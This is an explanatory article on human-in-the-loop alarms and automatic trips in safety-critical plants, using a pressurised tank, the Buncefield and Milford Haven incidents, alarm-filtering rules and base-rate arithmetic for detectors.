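# Human-in-the-loop alerting and automated response in safety-critical monitoring

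## From measurement to action: the parts of a monitoring system

Safety-critical monitoring is the continuous measurement of a physical process that could injure people, damage property or cut off an essential service if it ran out of control. Power grids, chemical plants, fuel depots, pipelines and waterworks all depend on it. Sensors measure the state of the process, and software compares the readings with what should be happening. When the two differ, either the software warns a person and no action follows until that person decides on it, or equipment acts by itself, for example by closing a valve or disconnecting a generator. Engineers call the first arrangement a human in the loop and the second an automatic response. Most plants use both, often on the same vessel, and did so long before machine-learning models could raise the warning or propose the response.

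### One tank, several layers

A pressurised tank of volatile, flammable liquid illustrates most of the parts of a monitoring system. The IEC (2003), the international standards body for electrical engineering, uses such a tank as a worked example in an annex to IEC 61511, its standard for safety systems in the process industries. A later edition has replaced that one, and the example's failure figures are illustrative assumptions, but the layout is typical. If liquid keeps flowing in when it should have stopped, the level and pressure rise until the tank releases flammable material into its surroundings.

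Ordinary process control is meant to keep this from starting. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses that value and a target, called the set point, to calculate a correction, which an actuator (such as a valve, breaker or motor) carries out. The cycle repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. In the IEC's tank, a transmitter measures the liquid level and the controller adjusts a valve to regulate it. The operator monitors the loop on a screen and can change the set point, but the loop runs without anyone's attention. HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes in its guidance on control systems that companies install process control mainly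 for economic reasons.

If a sensor sticks or a valve jams, however, the control loop can cause the pressure rise it was meant to correct. The next layer is therefore an alarm, which alerts an operator to an abnormal condition that needs a response within a limited time. The IEC's tank has a separate pressure transmitter for this purpose. When the pressure passes a preset limit, the alarm sounds and the operator has to stop the inflow.

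HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for its inspectors, treats any alarm that a company counts as protection against a major accident as a safety function that includes the sensor, the annunciator, the operator's response and the equipment through which the operator acts. The operator, like the other components, has a failure rate. HSE assumes that in a well-designed system the operator fails to take the correct action once in every ten demands. With exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, a company may be able to claim one in a hundred, but no better.

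If the pressure keeps rising, a trip (an automatic shutdown or disconnection) should close the tank's inlet valve, whatever the operator is doing. In HSE's guidance, alarms alert the operator when the plant leaves its normal operating limits, and trips keep it within its safe operating limits, beyond which the hazard begins. A training slide in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows the sequence as a rising line. The line crosses the alarm level, where the operator acts, then the trip level, where the safety system shuts the process down, then the point of mechanical shutdown, above which the slide indicates an explosion.

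The time an operator has to respond depends on the gap between the alarm level and the trip level, and on how fast the measured value is changing. If the alarm sounds at 8 bar, the trip acts at 10 bar and the pressure climbs by 0.2 bar a minute, the operator has ten minutes to find the cause and stop the inflow. At 2 bar a minute, the same settings leave one minute, which gives the operator little chance of preventing the trip.

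The last part is protection that needs neither measurement nor software. In the IEC's tank, a relief system releases the excess into a knock-out tank and then to a flare, which burns it.

### Why the shutdown layer stands apart

The IEC's tank has no trip to begin with, and the arithmetic shows that it needs something of the kind. The example assumes that overpressure occurs once in ten years, and that the alarm, the operator and the relief system each fail one time in ten. Material then reaches the environment in two ways. The alarm and the relief system may both fail:

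0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 releases a year

Or the alarm works, but the operator and the relief system fail:

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009 releases a year

Together that makes 0.0019 releases a year, or one in about 530 years. The target in the example is less than one in 10,000 years, so the tank's release rate is 19 times that limit.

More reliable operators would not be enough to meet the target. If operators failed one time in a hundred, which is HSE's best figure, instead of one in ten, the total would fall only to about 0.0011, because the alarm equipment would still fail one time in ten, leaving operators with no alarm to respond to. Adding another layer that fails once in a hundred demands would bring the original figure down to 0.000019, well inside the target.

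The assumed rate of overpressure is also plausible. HSE does not accept a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about eleven years) for a control system not designed as a safety system.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The IEC notes that its calculation excludes any common cause that could disable both the level sensor and the pressure alarm, and that such a cause could raise the risk significantly. If a trip takes its reading from the same sensor as the control loop, one stuck sensor disables both, even if the drawings show them as separate layers. HSE therefore expects designers to keep protective systems sufficiently independent of the control system and to account for anything the two still share, including components, power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel.

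The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, shows how such a calculation can be wrong for a real tank. The depot had the same layers of protection, though the hazard was overfilling rather than pressure. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the account by the two regulators who investigated, Tank 912 was taking in petrol on the night of 10 December 2005 when its gauge stuck. From 03:05 the display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The tank's three level alarms all depended on that gauge, so none could sound. Control room staff worked to alarms, waiting for one before acting, and nobody noticed the problem.

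A separate high-level switch should then have closed the inlet valves and sounded its own alarm, but it failed for an unrelated reason. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after 06:01, injuring over 40 people.

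The three alarms relied on the same gauge, so they counted as one layer of protection. The switch had its own hardware, and in that sense the design was sound, but poor management affected both the gauge and the switch. The gauge had been sticking on and off since August, and neither the site's managers nor the contractors dealt with it effectively. The case is hard to use as evidence for or against human operators, because they had ample time to stop a pump in the two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, but no reading from which they could tell that they needed to. The investigation board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* included overflow prevention that is both independent and automatic.

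### Who detects, who decides, and who can see why

Arguments about automation in control rooms often treat three separate choices as one. The first is whether to detect trouble with a fixed rule or a learned detector. A fixed rule is a condition that people write in advance and that does not change with new data. A learned detector is a model fitted to past data that flags readings that differ from the patterns in that data. The second choice is whether a person or a machine decides on the response. The third is whether the operator can see the reason for the response.

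Whether a system acts automatically is separate from whether people can understand its output. A trip on the tank with the rule "close the inlet valve if the pressure stays above 10 bar for two seconds" acts without human input, yet anyone who can read the rule and the pressure trace knows exactly why the valve closed. A learned detector trained on a year of normal flows, temperatures and pressures might only show the operator an anomaly score of 0.93. The operator then makes the whole decision but may have no idea what the score refers to.

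Here, a system is opaque when its operator cannot tell, in the time available, why it raised an alert or took an action. Opacity therefore depends partly on how much time the operator has and what the display shows. A detector is much less opaque if it names the flow meter that has departed from its usual pattern, and an engineer with a free afternoon may work out the reason for an alert when an operator with ninety seconds could not. Systems with fixed rules can also be opaque, since a trip that combines a dozen inputs can baffle the operator. That is one reason for every protection system to indicate, as HSE asks, that a demand occurred and that the necessary actions followed.

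Calling a system "AI" does not settle any of the three choices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, defines the term broadly enough to include ladder logic (the rule-based programs that run on industrial controllers) and even a class of safety shutdown systems. But it focuses mainly on machine learning, language models and AI agents. It lists a lack of explainability among their risks, which makes errors hard to diagnose and correct and the system hard to audit. Opacity therefore also causes problems after an incident, when engineers have to decide whether the plant is fit to restart.

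### Degrees of machine authority

People and automated systems can divide the work of monitoring and response in more than two ways. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits this work into four functions, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different extent. On the tank, the transmitter gathers the information. Analysis means judging whether the pressure is abnormal or soon will be. The decision is whether to close the inlet, slow the pump or wait, and the action is the movement of the valve. A pressure trip automates all four functions, and its analysis is a single comparison. The learned detector with its score of 0.93 automates only the gathering and analysis of information, but its analysis is much more elaborate.

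For the last two functions, decision and action, five degrees of machine authority cover most of the arrangements in use.

| Degree | What the software does at the tank | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Reports that the pressure is abnormal | The pressure keeps rising |
| Recommend | Proposes closing the inlet valve and leaves the operator to do it | The pressure keeps rising |
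| Act on approval | Prepares the command and sends it once the operator agrees | The pressure keeps rising |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces that it will close the valve in, say, 60 seconds | The valve closes |
| Act alone | Closes the valve and reports the fact | The valve closes |

The right-hand column matters more than the number of steps. Under the first three degrees, which keep a human in the loop, the response does not happen if the operator is busy, absent or unconvinced. Under a veto arrangement, also known as human on the loop, it goes ahead in the same circumstances. If the operator misses a message, a system that needs approval can therefore let a real danger grow, while one that waits only for a veto can allow a spurious trip, a shutdown that nobody needed. Which error is worse depends on the plant. Closing a tank's inlet unnecessarily usually loses some production. On a power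 grid, as NIST points out, the loss of one large generating unit can unbalance the system and set off a cascade of failures.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes a person's work rather than simply taking it over. At Buncefield, for example, the staff still had full authority to stop the filling at any moment. In practice, they relied on a gauge and its alarms to detect problems, so their authority was of little use if they did not know there was a decision to make.

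### Where plants use AI today

CISA and its partners sort uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a common way to rank an industrial site's equipment and networks from the machinery (level 0) to the business offices (levels 4 and 5).

| Level | What is there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supply data for training models and for spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
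| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and stores of historical data | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Agents and language models for workflow; joint analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |

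Predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery. Language models mostly stay at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. On the scale of five degrees of authority, most of the uses in the agencies' table inform or recommend. Level 1 is the exception, because there the controller itself balances loads and holds safe states. HSE's guidance says that companies should treat any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and assess its risks accordingly. That guidance is undated, but it is old enough to describe parts of a now-established safety standard as drafts. The agencies now state as fact that some modern controllers run such models. Their table includes both established and potential uses without counting either, so it shows where AI can be used in a plant but not how widely it is used.

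For each hazard, a designer must decide whether the plant should wait for a person before it acts, and for how long. If a learned model raises the alert or proposes the response, the designer must also decide what an operator or a fixed rule needs to be able to check before the action goes ahead.

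## Fixed rules that decide what becomes an alarm

An alarm system has to pick out, from a very large number of readings, the few that need an operator's attention. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes a 300-megawatt generating unit at a power station in Shandong, China, whose control system reads 24,079 variables five times a second. Engineers had attached alarms to only 1,942 of them, but in March 2014 the unit produced an average of 119 alarms every ten minutes, and 19 in the quietest ten minutes of the month.

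Plants limit the number of alarms with a series of fixed rules. The first compares one reading with one limit, and the last determines what appears on the operator's screen. Most of these rules work by ignoring something, so they can also hide an event that matters.

### Threshold and hysteresis

The simplest rule is a threshold, which triggers an alarm when a reading passes a fixed limit. This prevents alarms from ordinary variation within the limit, but it also misses faults that keep the reading within it. If a tank's alarm is set at 8 bar, a fault that raises the pressure from 6 bar to 7.9 bar goes unreported.

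Noise can carry even a steady process over its limit. Suppose that a pressure transmitter gives one reading a second, that its noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), and that the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean. A single reading then has a chance of 0.00135 of exceeding the threshold. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

86,400 × 0.00135 ≈ 117 false crossings a day

Engineers usually set thresholds further from normal running than that, but processes drift towards them. At the Shandong unit, one alarm depended on the difference between the hottest and coolest of 54 temperature sensors on the generator. While the difference hovered just under its 8°C limit, noise set off 105 alarms in an hour, none lasting more than two seconds.

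Hysteresis, also called a deadband, keeps an alarm from repeatedly switching on and off when a reading hovers near the limit. In the notation of *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a framework for running a chemical process with AI agents, a high alarm with threshold L and hysteresis h turns on when the reading reaches L and turns off only when it falls below L − h. If L is 8 bar and h is 0.3 bar, the alarm turns on at 8 bar and turns off below 7.7 bar.

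How much hysteresis helps depends on where the average pressure is relative to the threshold. If the average is at the threshold and the readings are independent, the signal crosses upwards about 21,600 times a day. A hysteresis of three standard deviations reduces that to about 116. But for the steady pressure in the first calculation, hysteresis prevents almost no alarms, because each stray reading is followed by one near the mean, which clears the alarm at once. Hysteresis can also hide a second event. If the pressure falls to 7.8 bar and then climbs again for a new reason, the alarm is still on from the first event and does not sound again.

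### Delay timers and what they cost

A delay timer holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time, or for a set number of readings in a row. It removes brief spikes. In the example above, if the alarm needs two successive readings over the threshold and the readings are independent, the chance of a false alarm is the square of the earlier figure:

86,400 × 0.00135² ≈ 0.16 false alarms a day, or about one in six days

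At the Shandong unit, a rule requiring three successive readings would have removed all 105 of the hour's temperature alarms.

Real readings are rarely independent. The pressure in a tank can change only so much from one second to the next, and a control loop adds to the correlation because each correction affects later readings. Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni (2017), in *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes*, point out that a feedback loop creates strong correlations even when the process itself has none, while most alarm design methods assume uncorrelated signals.

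If a reading above the threshold has an even chance of being followed by another, the day's 117 readings above the threshold come in about 58 clusters, half of which last for two readings or more. The two-reading rule then lets through about 29 false alarms a day instead of one every six days. A longer timer would help, but an engineer who chose its length by multiplying probabilities as if the readings were independent would greatly overestimate its effect.

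A timer delays the alarm when a fault is real. A long timer adds little delay if the fault is large, but it can hide a small fault almost completely. Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, derive the average delay for independent readings. Suppose a fault moves the average pressure exactly to the threshold, so that half of all readings exceed it. A plain threshold then delays the alarm by one second on average, and the two-reading rule delays it by five. If the rule requires fifteen readings in a row, the formula gives about 18 hours, because one low reading restarts the count. Correlated readings would shorten this wait because they produce longer runs above the threshold. For a fault that moves the average two standard deviations past the threshold, the delay under the fifteen-reading rule is only about 17 seconds.

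Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a vendor's guide, reproduces the starting values for delay timers and hysteresis in ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation. The timers start at 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 60 seconds for level and temperature, and the hysteresis at 1% to 5% of the instrument's range. The standard leaves the final choice to engineering judgement, which is needed because a delay shortens the time left to respond. When the tank's pressure is rising by 2 bar a minute, a 15-second timer takes a quarter of the one minute between alarm and trip.

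Some of the clearest measurements of how much timers reduce alarms come from hospitals. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a review, reports that a 14-second delay in an intensive care unit halved false alarms and a 19-second delay cut them by 67%. In trauma resuscitation, where researchers recorded 316,688 alarms from 6,701 patients, a five-second delay would have removed 49% of all alarms. The 49% includes both true and false alarms, so it is unclear how many useful warnings the delay would also have removed.

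A simulation in *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. Its monitor tracked 20 links between control loops through 151 overlapping stretches of data. With so many comparisons, even a strict threshold on each one gave a false alarm in 90% of the simulation runs in which nothing had changed. Raising the threshold and requiring it to be exceeded for longer reduced that to 10%. But the strictest setting missed 18 of 40 real changes, all of which the loosest had caught.

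### Rates of change and several sensors

A rate-of-change rule sounds the alarm when a reading changes too fast, whatever its level. Suppose the tank normally runs at 6 bar and the pressure starts rising by 2 bar a minute. As before, the threshold at 8 bar leaves the operator one minute before the trip at 10 bar. A rule that triggers on any rise faster than 1 bar a minute, measured over 15 seconds, leaves a minute and 45 seconds. It also does not go off for slow, harmless drift, such as the change between day and night. But a slow, dangerous rise of 0.2 bar a minute would not trigger it either, so it can supplement a threshold but not replace one. Measuring over 15 seconds matters because the pressure rises by only 0.03 bar in one second, and noise could easily hide or imitate a change that small.

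Voting compares several sensors that measure the same thing. The Shandong unit had three independent sensors for main steam temperature, each with its own high and low alarm, and at times noise pushed just one of them over the limit. Wang and colleagues recommend combining the three into one high alarm and one low alarm. A common rule, two-out-of-three voting, triggers the alarm only when at least two sensors cross the limit. With the same noise as in the earlier example, three separate alarms would give 350 false crossings a day, while two-out-of-three voting would give one every two days without delaying the alarm.

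A voting rule discards a lone sensor's reading even when it is right, for instance because that sensor is the one nearest a hot spot. Voting also fails if the sensors share a fault. At Buncefield, one gauge fed all three level alarms, so a fault in the gauge would have made all three wrong in the same way.

### Suppression by state, and grouping under a first cause

Many readings are abnormal only in some circumstances. When operators at the Shandong unit shut down a feedwater pump, the flow through it fell below 50 tonnes an hour and raised a low-flow alarm, although a pump that is off should have no flow. State-based suppression hides an alarm when the equipment's state explains it. This could remove many alarms, since according to Siemens, more than half of the alarms that stay on in many control rooms concern motors that are not running.

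This rule works only if the recorded state is correct. If the control system wrongly registers a running pump as stopped, the rule hides that pump's alarms. It can also hide the consequences of an unplanned stop, so the stop itself needs an alarm.

Grouping applies to alarms that one failure causes in many places. A failing distillation column can set off hundreds of them. Software can show the operator the probable cause and hide the alarms that follow from it, either by using a map of which equipment affects which or by marking the alarm that came first. The second method takes little work but is unreliable. The first alarm is not always the closest to the cause, as Wang and colleagues note, because the order also depends on where engineers set the thresholds and how fast each variable moves. Grouping can also hide a second, unrelated fault if its alarms resemble the consequences of the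 first.

### Priority and shelving

Priority ranks alarms but doesn't remove any. The ranking is normally based on how bad the consequence would be and how long the operator has to prevent it, so that an operator with several alarms at once can start with the most urgent. Whether operators do better with ranked alarms has to be tested by experiment. The ranking is useless if engineers mark too many alarms as high priority. It can also delay attention to a low-priority alarm that is an early sign of something worse.

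Shelving is the one filter that operators apply themselves. An operator who knows that a faulty sensor is causing an alarm can hide the alarm for a set period, after which it reappears. The system should list all shelved alarms so that the next shift knows about them. Shelving removes nuisance alarms that no designer anticipated, but a shelved alarm can't warn the operator if the real condition occurs. Acknowledging an alarm does much less. It records that the operator has seen the alarm and leaves the underlying condition and any trip unchanged.

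### Rationalisation: does the alarm need to exist?

None of these filters checks whether an alarm was worth having in the first place. When each alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, engineers installed few of them, perhaps 30 to 50 for a process unit. In a computerised control system, an engineer can add an alarm with a few clicks, so the number grew. At one plant that Wang and colleagues mention, it rose from 150 to 14,000.

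Rationalisation is a review of existing and proposed alarms to decide which are justified. For each alarm, a team of engineers and operators establishes what abnormal condition it indicates, what would cause that condition, what would happen if nobody responded, and what the operator should do. The team also checks whether another alarm already covers the same condition. For each alarm it keeps, the team sets a limit and a priority, estimates the time available to respond, and records its reasons. Without that record, engineers may hesitate to remove an alarm years later because they assume someone had a reason for it.

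Two groups of alarms at the Shandong unit would fail this review. The first is the three high alarms for steam temperature, which duplicate one another. The second group sounded whenever a control loop switched from automatic to manual. Operators often made the switch themselves, and then no response was needed. An alarm is useful when the loop switches by itself, because the operator has to find out why.

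Designers should test the time limits for responding to alarms, not just estimate them. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025), written for the particle accelerators at Fermilab in the United States, requires these tests to be done with real operators in simulated events. Even an accurate alarm is not effective if operators cannot reliably finish responding in time.

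Because a full review takes a lot of work, the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a body within Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, allows an existing plant to begin with its "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and needlessly. According to Siemens, 10 to 20 measurement points can produce up to 80% of alarms. If the plant still misses its targets afterwards, it should review the whole list. At some facilities with more than 15,000 configured alarms, such reviews have removed over half.

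### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual targets come from three documents: ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from Britain's Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The IChemE Safety Centre lists their figures side by side, using the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth edition of its guide.

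| Measure for one operator's console | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1; above 2 is poor | Same |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | – |
| Stale alarms (on for more than 24 hours) | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1%, at most 5% | – |
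| Split between low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15% and 5% | Same |

The average of one alarm every ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about that long to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. That is 144 alarms a day, and the noisy pressure reading in the first example would by itself produce four fifths of that number.

Some control rooms do meet the target. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study by an industry consortium, covered 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm in ten minutes, and another quarter or so averaged between one and two. The rest, roughly two in five, exceeded the manageable rate. These figures are now more than twenty years old.

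The averages are also the least important numbers in the table, because they mostly describe quiet periods, when operators hardly need alarms. A plant could meet them and still overwhelm its operators during an upset, or meet them by suppressing alarms it ought to keep. The peak rate and the time in flood are better measures of whether the system works when people depend on it. Under the common definition, a flood begins when ten or more alarms arrive within ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

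### Where the rules fail

Engineers usually set thresholds for normal running, but the normal values change during an upset. In one incident at the Shandong unit, the water level in the boiler drum dropped sharply, so the control system increased the flow from a feedwater pump. The flow passed its limit of 560 tonnes an hour and set off a high alarm, although the pump was responding correctly. The current drawn by the pump ahead of it had risen in the usual proportion to the flow, so Wang and colleagues suggest a limit that rises and falls with that current.

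Separate limits can also miss real trouble. Two related readings, such as a high current and a low flow, may each be within limits even though healthy equipment never produces them together. A fixed rule can check for such a combination, but only if somebody has thought of it and written it down.

Fixed rules are generally weak in conditions nobody foresaw. At Buncefield, an alarm set only to detect a high level could not catch the stuck gauge. A rule that compared the inflow with the change in level could have caught it, if the depot could measure the inflow. Rationalisation does not remove the problem, because the review team can only assess causes it has imagined. Fixed rules that vet actions proposed by an AI have the same limitation.

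Floods are a different kind of failure, because most of the alarms in one may be correct. On 24 January 2014, a high steam pressure alarm came on at the Shandong unit at 23:36:07. The operators adjusted the coal feed in the wrong direction, and the pressure kept rising. When they noticed, they shut down two coal mills. The pressure then fell so fast that the water level in the boiler drum surged past its upper limit, and the unit tripped at 23:49:13. In those 13 minutes, 80 different alarms came on. The first alarm pointed to the right problem, and the operators responded to it incorrectly. Better filtering might have helped them notice the mistake but would not have prevented it.

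The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, is the best-known case of an alarm flood. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, an electrical storm upset several units on the morning of 24 July 1994, and lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. Over the following hours, all the neighbouring cracking company's units shut down except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Staff tried to keep the cracker running when they should have shut it down.

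A valve at the outlet of one of the cracker's vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full. The liquid then flowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which was not designed to take it, and a pipe at the flare drum failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source roughly 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until the Tuesday evening.

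In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Even split equally, that would have been about 13 times the ISA-18.2 maximum for each operator. Siemens, drawing on HSE's full investigation report, reports that the operators had abandoned the alarm system as "more of a hindrance than a help". HSE lists the excessive number of alarms among the failures because it made the operators' response less effective.

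Grouping and state-based suppression would have reduced the number of alarms, but they could not have revealed that the valve was shut. A rule that relied on the valve's indicated position would have used false information. HSE also criticises the control room's displays for giving no overview of the process. An overview comparing flow into and out of the vessel might have exposed the blockage hours earlier. The flood of 275 alarms made the situation harder to recover, but by then the operators had spent much of the day unaware that the valve was shut.

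### Rules for detecting attacks

Software that monitors a plant's computer network for intruders also uses fixed rules. A signature rule detects a pattern that analysts have linked to a known attack, such as a particular sequence of bytes or a reprogramming command sent to a controller by a computer that has no legitimate reason to send one. It doesn't detect anything else, including attacks that nobody has yet described. It can also trigger a false alarm during legitimate work, for example when a maintenance engineer connects from an unfamiliar laptop.

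A correlation rule combines events that mean little individually. It might raise an alert if five failed logins, a successful login and a change to a controller's program all occur within ten minutes. This prevents alerts from forgotten passwords alone, much as a delay timer filters out brief spikes. However, an intruder who spread the same steps over two days would not trigger the rule.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when a detector makes frequent decisions. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which evaluates detectors of attacks that disturb a plant's process, considers a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% about 29, which is a fifth of the 144 alarms a day that EEMUA 191 allows an operator for the whole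 process. The calculation does not apply directly to signature rules, which check every message on the network rather than one sample every 30 seconds. The number of false alerts they produce depends on the traffic and on how narrowly analysts have written each pattern. A rule that checks a million messages a day would produce 1,000 false alerts at an error rate of 0.1%.

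## False alarms, rare events and where to set the threshold

Raising a threshold or lengthening a delay reduces false alarms, but it also makes the system miss more real events. Signal detection theory quantifies this tradeoff. Radar researchers had worked out the theory by the mid-1950s, and psychologists then adopted it. It applies equally to a pressure alarm, a learned detector and a person watching a screen.

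### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a partial blockage at the tank's outlet raises the average pressure from its usual 6 bar to 6.6 bar, well below the alarm at 8 bar. Software checks the pressure once a minute for this early sign. Noise spreads the readings around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. The two curves overlap, so a reading of 6.3 bar could occur with or without the blockage.

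An alert during a blockage is a hit, and no alert is a miss. During normal running, an alert is a false alarm, and no alert is a correct rejection. Sensitivity is the share of minutes with a blockage that produce an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal minutes that do. With the threshold at 6.3 bar, the sensitivity is 93% and the false-positive rate is 6.7%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 bar cuts the false-positive rate to 0.6% but also lowers the sensitivity to 69%.

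That change makes the detector more cautious but no better at telling the two conditions apart. The theory measures that ability by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 0.6/0.2 = 3. If a better transmitter cut the noise to 0.129 bar, d′ would rise to 4.65, and the threshold of 6.3 bar would give a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. This would reduce both kinds of error at once, which no change of threshold can do. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, describe two separate ways to improve a yes-or-no diagnosis: make it more accurate, or place the threshold so that the true cases do not come with an unreasonable number of false alarms. On a ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against false-positive rate, changing the threshold moves the detector along the same curve, while improving the detector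 raises the curve.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that standard signal detection theory sorts every state of the world into signal or noise, with nothing in between. Conditions in most plants vary by degree, but under the theory a slight blockage and an almost complete one both count as danger.

### Why most alerts about a rare event are false

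With a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it is tempting to think that 99 alerts in 100 will be true. The share of alerts that are true, the positive predictive value, also depends on the base rate, p, which is how often the danger occurs. Of all the minutes checked, a share p × sensitivity are dangerous and produce an alert. A further share, (1 − p) × false-positive rate, are normal and produce one anyway. So:

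positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

If one minute in 10,000 is dangerous, the 1,440 minutes of a day contain 0.144 dangerous ones on average, or about one a week:

True alerts: 0.144 × 0.99 ≈ 0.14 a day

False alarms: 1,439.86 × 0.01 ≈ 14.4 a day

Positive predictive value: 0.14 / (0.14 + 14.4) ≈ 1%

If one minute in ten were dangerous, 92% of the same detector's alerts would be true. Fourteen false alarms a day are only a tenth of the 144 daily alarms that the usual guidance allows an operator. A control room could cope with one such detector, but ten of them would use up the allowance, and about 99 in every 100 of their alerts would be false.

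Overall accuracy is misleading here, because this detector is right in 99% of minutes, but a disconnected one that never raised an alert would be right in 99.99%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure of intrusion detectors because worthless correct rejections dominate it. He also found that some papers define "false alarm rate" as false alarms divided by normal cases, while others divide false alarms by alerts. For the tank's detector, the first definition gives 1% and the second 99%.

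The best-known statement of the problem comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of one record in 50,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of its alerts would be true. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Sensitivity matters much less, since at the lower false-positive rate, reducing it from 100% to 70% lowers the share of true alerts from two thirds to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits a detector's usefulness.

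He compared this requirement with the few test results then available. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector came close to the required rate, though he doubted that its results would carry over to real networks. His base rate was an assumption, and it depends on what counts as one event. An intruder who spends hours in someone else's account leaves far more than ten records, which gives the detector many more chances to catch the intrusion.

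Erbacher calculated that a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, with a false-positive rate of 0.37% per packet, would produce over 440,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, reviewing them all would take about 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation treats each packet as a separate case, so it is better read as an argument for grouping alerts than as a staffing estimate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites one large security operation in which only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

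### Adding a second check

A second source of evidence can remove far more false alarms than a higher threshold does for the same number of misses. Suppose a fixed rule checks each of the detector's alerts against a flow meter, and passes it to the operator only if the flow out of the tank has also dropped. If the rule passes 95% of true alerts and 2% of false ones:

True alerts: 0.1426 × 0.95 ≈ 0.135 a day

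False alarms: 14.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.29 a day

Positive predictive value: 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.29) ≈ 32%

Missed events: 1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 6%

The operator now receives an alert every two or three days, and about one in three is true, but the share of events missed rises from 1% to 6%. Raising the detector's own threshold until it also missed 6% of events would leave 1.4 false alarms a day, five times as many, and only 9% of alerts would be true.

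This calculation assumes that errors are independent, as did multiplying the failure rates of the tank's layers of protection. The table shows what happens if the detector and the rule both use the pressure transmitter, and a transmitter fault causes some of the detector's false alarms, all of which the rule passes.

| Share of the detector's false alarms with a shared cause | False alarms a day after the rule | Share of alerts that are true |
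|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 32% |
| 10% | 1.7 | 7% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 3% |
| 50% | 7.3 | 2% |

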